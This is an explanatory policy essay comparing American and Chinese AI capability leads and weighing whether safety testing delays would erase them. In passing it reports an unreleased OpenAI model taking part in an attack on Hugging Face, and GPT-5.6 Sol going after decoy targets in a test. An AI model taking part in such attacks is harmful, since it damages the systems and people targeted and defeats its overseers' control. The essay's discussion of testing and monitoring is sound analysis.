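Estimates based on public tests may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is.

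| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days, or 64 when Kimi's weights came out |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, at release | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
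| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

All of these compare open-weight models with closed ones. That is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. But it leaves out closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's strongest, so the American lead over China as a whole could be shorter.

### Models that companies have not released

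Raschka and Epoch both date an American ability from its public release, but the company that built it may have had it for months by then. OpenAI was evaluating Astra in early August, about four weeks before any customer got it. Another OpenAI model, which the company never named or released, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI deactivated the model, according to Fortune (2026).

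Anthropic has a model it calls "Model 2" that appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, its best product at the time, but is not included in any public ranking. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic's staff use both models heavily for coding and generating data, but the company has no plan to sell Model 2.

Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the American lead in unreleased models could be longer or shorter than the lead in public ones. Raschka says only that labs may have reached the scores earlier in private.

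Which American lead matters depends on why someone cares about the race. Brad Smith thinks foreign customers will decide it, so for him only models on sale count. Dario Amodei cares about which country builds powerful AI first, so a model that only Anthropic's staff can use counts as much as one on sale. A rule that delays public release shortens the lead Smith cares about, but it doesn't affect the one Amodei cares about unless it also restricts how companies use their models internally.

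### The limits on GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Officials had already made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI adviser, objected that the president had promised to win the race by favoring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

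Axios added that the government might be imposing a speed limit on only American companies, and that two security evaluations showed Chinese models had caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity. If they had, the limits would have protected very little. But Chinese models probably hadn't fully caught up, because the UK institute and Epoch both found them several months behind in cybersecurity.

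Chinese models were also gaining users at the time on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Axios attributes this to a focus on cutting costs, so the increase is poor evidence that the limits drove customers away.

Several investors and executives complained less about the delay than about not knowing the rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

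### The Astra delay

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it was slowing down Astra. It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

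The release began 27 days later, on September 3. According to *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), a limited set of organizations got Astra first, and OpenAI said other paying customers would follow over the coming days.

It is unclear how late that was, because OpenAI does not appear to have published an original release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the timing as unclear even before the announcement. The August decision can have delayed the release by at most 27 days, plus a few more for ordinary customers, and by less if OpenAI had been planning to launch later that month. But OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack in July, which may have set Astra back before anyone announced a delay.

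OpenAI used the time to test Astra further and strengthen its safeguards. By September 1 it had decided that the model met the Critical threshold. During one evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and used them in an attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

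Another test copied the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and included decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, went after the decoys 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the progress came during the delay.

#### What rivals did during the wait

Anthropic did not slow down when OpenAI did. On August 14 it said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On September 1, two days before Astra came out, it released updated versions of Fable and Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that these versions interrupted users 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity.

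The updated Fable was Fable 5.1, from which Raschka counts America's lead. America therefore still had a leading model despite OpenAI's delay, because a domestic rival released one. A mandate would hold back every large American developer, so no domestic rival could release a leading model in the meantime. OpenAI's delay may still have shortened the measured lead slightly. If OpenAI had released Astra in mid-August and it had matched Kimi's later score, Raschka would have started counting about two weeks earlier.

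In China, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a week into the wait. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) asks how such a small model could match the leading public American ones, and whether the results were real. Epoch's later cybersecurity scores put GLM-5.3 well behind Astra.

The wait doesn't seem to have done OpenAI lasting harm. Mantell and Stewart report that by late October Astra shared first place with Opus 5.5 on Epoch's general index. But that ranking would not reflect customers who signed with Anthropic in August.

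### Comparing a four-week wait with a three-month lead

Suppose the lead is 13 weeks, about Raschka's 93 days. Suppose also that a law adds four weeks between the end of training and the release of every American model, while Chinese companies carry on as before.

Delaying only the public release reduces the public lead from 13 weeks to nine, where it stays. The same delay would reduce a cybersecurity lead of 26 weeks to 22.

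If training the next model also has to wait, the fourth model comes out 16 weeks late and the 13-week lead is gone. A company that makes four models a year would lose the lead in about a year.

In the cases in between, model number *n* comes out *w* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *f*) weeks late, where *w* is the wait in weeks and *f* is the share of it that also delays the next model's training. The table uses a wait of four weeks.

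| Model | Only release waits (*f* = 0) | Training waits half as long (*f* = 0.5) | Training waits just as long (*f* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 weeks late | 4 weeks late | 4 weeks late |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Third | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Fourth | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Sixth | 4 | 14 | 24 |

Companies do sometimes pause training. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, while smaller runs continued. This pause is closer to the middle column than to the first.

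But OpenAI stopped training because its models had become dangerous to train and test, and engineers needed time to isolate the computers from the internet. If a law required only tests of finished models, a company would have no reason to stop training the next one unless testing and training needed the same staff or chips. A law that also covered safety during training could cause the kind of delay that grows, and its supporters would have to show that the danger justified the delay.

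The table also assumes that all four weeks are added to the testing a model already gets. GPT-4 had six months of testing, so a four-week minimum would have added no time, while GPT-4o had about one week and would have needed three more. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the first open model to match GPT-4o was China's DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. With three more weeks of testing, GPT-4o's lead would still have been about six months.

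A law could require companies to meet a safety standard instead of testing for a set number of weeks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving companies "enough time" to meet such a standard. This would save time on harmless models, but nobody could predict how long a dangerous one would take.

### Scott Alexander's estimate of 1 to 2%

Scott Alexander estimated how much money and computing power safety rules would require, rather than how many weeks. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), written before any of these delays, he concluded that the rules would affect the race by "maybe 1-2%."

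He estimated that METR spends $5 million a year on testing and Apollo Research $15 million, and on that basis supposed that a large company would spend $25 million. Training GPT-6 would cost perhaps $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He allowed another 1% for later rules, such as requirements for outside audits and chips that report their location.

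Alexander also assumed that America had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. If costs rose by 2%, an American company could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times as large. If the lead in time is proportional to the logarithm of the computing advantage, this would shorten it by three to six days.

The assumption about computing power holds up fairly well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. But the lead in time inferred from that advantage looks too long. Public models suggest a lead of months, and a given delay uses up a larger share of a three-month lead than of a two-year one.

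A bigger problem is that companies can't recover lost time by spending more. Alexander bases his allowance for delay on a rough guess by people he doesn't name. Waiting four weeks with a finished model costs little money, but it uses 30% of a 93-day lead. His estimate is convincing for rules that mainly cost money, but it is much less informative about a rule that makes companies wait.

The bills he had in mind, mainly SB 53 and an earlier version of the RAISE Act, were also mild, so his figure shouldn't be applied to a law that requires a government agency to finish testing before launch.

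OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models during training and tests took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them did. That isn't 20% of the company's whole budget, and no law required the monitoring. But the estimate suggests that thorough safety work on the most capable models can take far more resources than Alexander allowed for.

Alexander considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten. A 10% increase in costs would reduce the American advantage from ten times to about nine, which on his assumptions means losing two weeks to a month. He argued that anyone worried about that should worry more about chips. He cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China advanced chips openly could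 cut the advantage to about two times.

That comparison is persuasive against people who oppose testing but favor chip sales, but someone who wants tight export controls and no testing mandate can accept all of it. Alexander's reply to that position is that safety rules may help protect the lead. SB 53 makes companies describe how they secure unreleased models, and if China can't steal a model, it has to build its own.

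### How much Chinese companies test

A mandate would widen the difference between the two countries if Chinese companies spent little time on testing, and their safety disclosures suggest that they might. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to that model, and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

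The count measures what the companies published, and they may have tested models without saying so. It also doesn't measure how many days testing took. Nine companies released 857 models, so many were probably minor versions that a developer in any country might release without a separate report. A count of American releases by the same method would make the figure easier to interpret.

Some unpublished testing does take place. CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese government, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and has found serious risks in Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute keeps most of the reported results anonymous, so outsiders can't match them to particular models.

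Moonshot gave a fuller account of one model in October 2026, after the period SemiAnalysis covered. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that before releasing the model's weights, Moonshot measured how well it could write working attacks on software and reduced that ability.
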